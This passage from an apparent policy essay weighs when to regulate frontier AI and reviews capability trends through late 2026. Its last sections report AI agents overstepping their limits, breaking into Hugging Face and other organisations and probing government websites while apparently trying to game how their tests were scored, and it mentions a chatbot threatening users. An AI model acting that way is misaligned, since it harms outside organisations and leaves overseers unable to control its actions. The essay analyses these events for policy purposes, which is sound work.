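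That assumes the warning always comes. If it fails to come half the time, and the government then pays the full 100 on top of the cost of the system, the warning system is the cheapest option only at probabilities between about 5% and 15%. The superforecasters should still choose it, but the specialists should now prefer to act early. The value of a trigger therefore depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

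### Can a range justify anything?

Someone who wants to delay can point to the slow end of the range, and someone who wants strict rules can point to the fast end. Neither has misread the report, because it calls both ends plausible. This is a fair criticism of how people use a range, but it applies less to a decision with stated costs. In the example, the advocate of delay has to claim either that acceleration is less than 11% likely or that the costs are wrong, and opponents can dispute that claim.

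A related worry is that whoever writes the most extreme scenario could largely determine the policy. If the disaster in the example were worse, so that waiting caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 11% to about 1%. People also seem to respond more readily to danger than to benefits. When the Government Office for Science commissioned a small study of public reactions to its first scenarios, participants found the risks easy to imagine but the main opportunities harder to grasp and value.

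Officials can check whether their policy depends on one extreme scenario by removing that scenario and seeing whether their choice changes. If it does, they should look harder at how plausible the scenario is. They shouldn't discard it just because it is vivid, since a rare but very harmful event can be a good reason to act.

### How much evidence to ask for first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that tries to avoid these problems by waiting for firm evidence favours inaction, even though waiting sounds neutral. One reason it gives is that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what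 had caused them. A lack of past accidents can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

They add that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The comparison is a useful warning, but it can't show that critics of AI regulation are wrong, because the dangers of tobacco, acid rain and climate change all turned out to be real. A fairer test would also include technologies that people feared but that proved relatively safe.

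Casper and colleagues' best argument relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

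They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine fully in force in the European Union and five more partly in force. The UK had only one, its AI Security Institute. Several governments have since moved toward such measures. Bengio and colleagues note that California passed a law in 2025 on safety frameworks and incident reporting, though they think it is too early to judge its effects.

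The people who ask for more evidence don't all want the same thing. Casper and colleagues quote California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they themselves supported a registry and incident reporting. Their position is close to that of Casper, who worked with Bommasani on both full editions of the international report. They differ mainly on whether the government should make companies provide the information.

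### What if early regulation costs more?

The strongest argument for waiting is that acting early could do more harm than assumed, even if the reports are right about the dangers. In the 2025 edition, Bengio calls the benefits of general-purpose AI vast but leaves them outside the report's scope, and says that good policy has to consider them too. Someone who relies on the report alone will therefore learn much more about the downsides of waiting than about those of acting early. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that faster development should bring productivity gains and scientific breakthroughs sooner. Some members of Congress who opposed the Californian bill also feared that it would make the US less competitive.

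Suppose these losses raise the cost of acting early to 50 if progress slows and 60 if it accelerates, while the cost of waiting stays at 0 and 100 respectively. The largest regret is now 50 for acting early and 40 for waiting, so the regret rule favours waiting. To minimise expected cost, the government should act early only if acceleration is more than about 56% likely. A critic can therefore take the risk of acceleration very seriously and still reasonably oppose early regulation.

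This argument is stronger against rules that would delay or forbid useful products than against a register or a duty to report incidents, which Casper and colleagues expect to be much cheaper. They point out that the leading developers had already promised to take the most burdensome measures on their list, such as risk assessments. But they don't measure the costs, and a company that hadn't planned to take any of these measures would face a larger burden than one that had.

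Critics also worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a good reply to someone who trusts policymakers to interpret the information well, but less convincing to someone who expects them to overreact to an alarming test result, one of the two mistakes that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

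## How the judgments compare with events up to late 2026

By December 2026, more than three years had passed since the UK government's first papers on frontier AI, and almost two since the first full international report. Most of the scenarios run until 2030, so nobody can score them yet. But some projections were for 2026 and can be checked now, and events can already provide evidence against others.

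### Compute, money and data

In 2025, Bengio projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use about 100 times the training compute of the largest models of 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, roughly 24 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The two models came out 28 months apart, and compute growing 4x a year would increase 25-fold in that time. Training compute was therefore on trend until the middle of 2025.

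The trend is harder to follow after that. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw Anthropic's training compute, but the company redacted the detailed description of the data. Outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's three newest models, which METR could identify only by codename, with Bengio's projection.

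Data centres' power capacity provides an indirect check on the projected size of training runs. In 2024 Bengio thought that a site with nearly 1 gigawatt could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. In September 2026, Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres put xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, so a run of the projected size was physically possible on schedule. But companies also use data centres to serve customers and run experiments, so a site's capacity doesn't show how large any one training run was.

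Spending went well beyond the forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues cited an expectation that five US technology companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), counted $410 billion in 2025 and plans for $725 billion in 2026 from four companies, a total 54% above the forecast for five. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT also grew, from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million by late 2025. Annex A lists slow adoption as one of four ways the current approach could falter, and so far it hasn't happened.

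Annex A also cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. The UK government warned that this could raise costs and hold back more capable models. METR saw no data shortage at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

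This doesn't refute the estimate, because demand may have outstripped the supply of good text while developers turned to substitutes. Annex A mentioned two, synthetic data and the vast stock of non-language data. Many recent gains have come in coding and mathematics, where synthetic data works best. The warning was about a real constraint, but it was wrong to read it as a date for the end of progress.

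Annex A was less accurate about who would compete. The UK government expected a few companies to lead, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and named Amazon and Apple as possible entrants within 18 months. None of the six is Chinese. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors' systems, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models, according to GO-Science.

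### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, including 66 short new ones, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. The curve has the form

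P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which makes b about 0.83. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and would still fail about 6% of those that take five minutes. The horizon is therefore neither a length up to which a model is reliable nor one beyond which it is useless.

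In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a revised set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, though GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, so nobody could tell how far above 16 hours it was.

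These results are above all four of the OECD's projections. The projections hardly differ in the first few months, and if they start from GPT-5's release in August 2025, they all give about four hours for February 2026, a third of Opus 4.6's result. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, since the projections start from the old figure for GPT-5. But starting from the new figure of 214 minutes and doubling every seven months still gives only about six and a half hours.

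The time-horizon figures also exaggerate how fast AI improved in 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GO-Science compares a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024 with 12 hours in February 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings. Nearly three of those doublings fall below 30 minutes, where progress was easier, but this doesn't explain the growth since GPT-5.

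In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what happens if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could therefore be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The same error would also shift GPT-5's horizon, so the growth between the two models would remain. He couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

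### Other measures of capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the rate has been fairly steady, at about 14 to 16 points a year.

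METR found something different inside Anthropic. The company keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two indices can both be right. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody who looks only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.)

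"Twice as fast" here means twice as many points a year. That is twice as much progress only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, which nobody has shown. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but much weaker evidence of how much better.

Single tests are easier to interpret, but they soon become too easy to measure progress. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two tests. Even so, the forecast in the 2026 international report now looks much too cautious. Experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level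 problems by 2027, and those are easier than the ones Astra solved.

Progress has been slower on OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In 2023 the UK government's example of an autonomous agent was AutoGPT, which people claimed had built an app but which often got stuck in a loop. Completing a third of the tasks that would take a researcher most of a day is much better than that. But it is surprisingly little given METR's measurements, in which several models already had 50% time horizons (the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time) of more than most of a day.

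### Which scenario, and which word?

The AI Disappoints scenario already looks wrong about capability. In it, AI in 2030 struggles with tasks of more than a few steps, but agents now work for hours. AI in the scenario also still makes factual mistakes, as it does today. A defender of the scenario could point to those mistakes, or to the three years left before it ends. But developers rarely lose an ability once they have it, so the scenario would have to change a lot to fit.

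The 2025 international report's terms "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" are harder to apply. Bengio used "rapid" for the pace of the years up to 2024. By every measure above, AI has since improved at least that fast on tasks with clear answers, so "slow" doesn't fit 2025 and 2026. Whether "extremely rapid" fits depends on the starting point.

Take the tripling of the 2018 to 2024 pace that forecasters considered for the 2026 edition. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls short of it, but METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress had already sped up. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 in 2024, as on Epoch AI's index, and by 1.9 again in late 2025, it is now

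1.9 × 1.9 ≈ 3.6

times what it was before 2024. This is a rough calculation, since it combines two different indices and applies the result to one company. But it means that the same year of progress could count as rapid compared with 2025 and extremely rapid compared with 2022. Superforecasters had given the threefold speed-up a chance of 8%, and specialists 20%. If other measures eventually confirm it, both groups will have put it too low, though one event can't show that either group was badly calibrated.

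METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3, most people would say the past year had continued much as before.

### Where progress is weaker

Almost all of these measures use tasks with checkable answers. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who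 contributed to the international reports, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the usual charts mislead people about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those it can complete on METR's tests. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon (the length of task AI can complete) at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on those tests implied. He thinks this is because test designers need tasks a computer can mark, and such tasks are tidier than most work.

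This is a strong objection to the claim that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of anyone's job. It is less decisive about the trend, because researchers may give agents harder and vaguer assignments as they improve, which could keep the success rate flat. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

AI research at Anthropic does not yet sustain itself. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI, mainly AI that assists people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Staff described signs that this could change soon. OpenAI also calls people "still central". Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training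 run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Anthropic's staff also report much larger gains than the company's results show. Those who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Both could be true if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, because

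1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

It is at least as likely that people overestimate the help they get, as the experienced programmers in the early 2025 trial did.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic thought the published version was "missing too much". Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it access and free use of models. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, a fact that an organisation trying to please either side would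 have had reason to leave out.

Experts remain as far apart as they were in 2023. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding: AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Even thezvi, who is very worried, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

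### Agents that broke into other organisations

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the international report both said that existing systems lacked the capabilities for active loss of control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

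Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Anthropic disclosed another case, and OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites.

None of this contradicts the January 2025 judgment, which was about the systems of that time. The cases also fall short of what Bengio means by loss of control, because the developers could still stop their systems. But OpenAI was slow to stop its agents. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

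The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) reject the idea of "runaway" models. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that the real cause was poor security, and that talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They are right about the blame, because a company that connects a hacking agent to the internet chooses to do so.

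But poor security and capable agents both contributed to the incidents. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires capabilities, a propensity to misuse them and an opportunity to do so, and the companies' mistakes created the opportunity. Given the same opportunity, the AutoGPT of 2023 would probably have got stuck in a loop. The incidents are therefore evidence that some of the capabilities now exist and that agents will cross a boundary to do better on a task. They give no evidence that any system wanted to escape, hid a long-term plan or could have kept running for long once its developer tried to shut it down.

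The events also resemble part of Unpredictable Advanced AI, a 2023 GO-Science scenario in which interacting agents hijack other people's data and computers to complete their tasks. GO-Science set this in the late 2020s, with open-source developers building the agents, but the actual events happened sooner and inside a big laboratory.

Warning thresholds have proved hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and says Anthropic's public report understated how fast progress was accelerating. Governments without access to a company's internal data will find it much harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, since even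 the company and an assessor with that access can disagree.

### Pauses and delayed releases

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After another incident in September, it said it would stop all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not.

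The effect on capability seems small so far. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time of Amodei's appeal. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197* (thezvi) described as more intelligent but in many ways less useful. The incidents did change what some researchers work on. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with growth speeding up significantly after July.

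Delayed releases also make the record harder to interpret. If companies withhold their best models, public test scores will suggest a slowdown even while development speeds up. METR could detect progress at Anthropic that public scores missed only because the company gave it access.

The reports barely covered the possibility that developers would choose to stop. Annex A lists four ways the current approach could falter, such as a shortage of compute or data, and none of them is a developer's choice. In 2026, the clearest interruptions came from decisions companies made in response to what their systems had done. A condition such as "if rapid AI progress continues" does not distinguish between these two kinds of slowdown, though they affect the judgment that depends on it differently. The danger may never arise if the technology reaches a limit, but if developers slow down because they believe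 the warning and nothing then goes wrong, the outcome won't show whether the warning was right.
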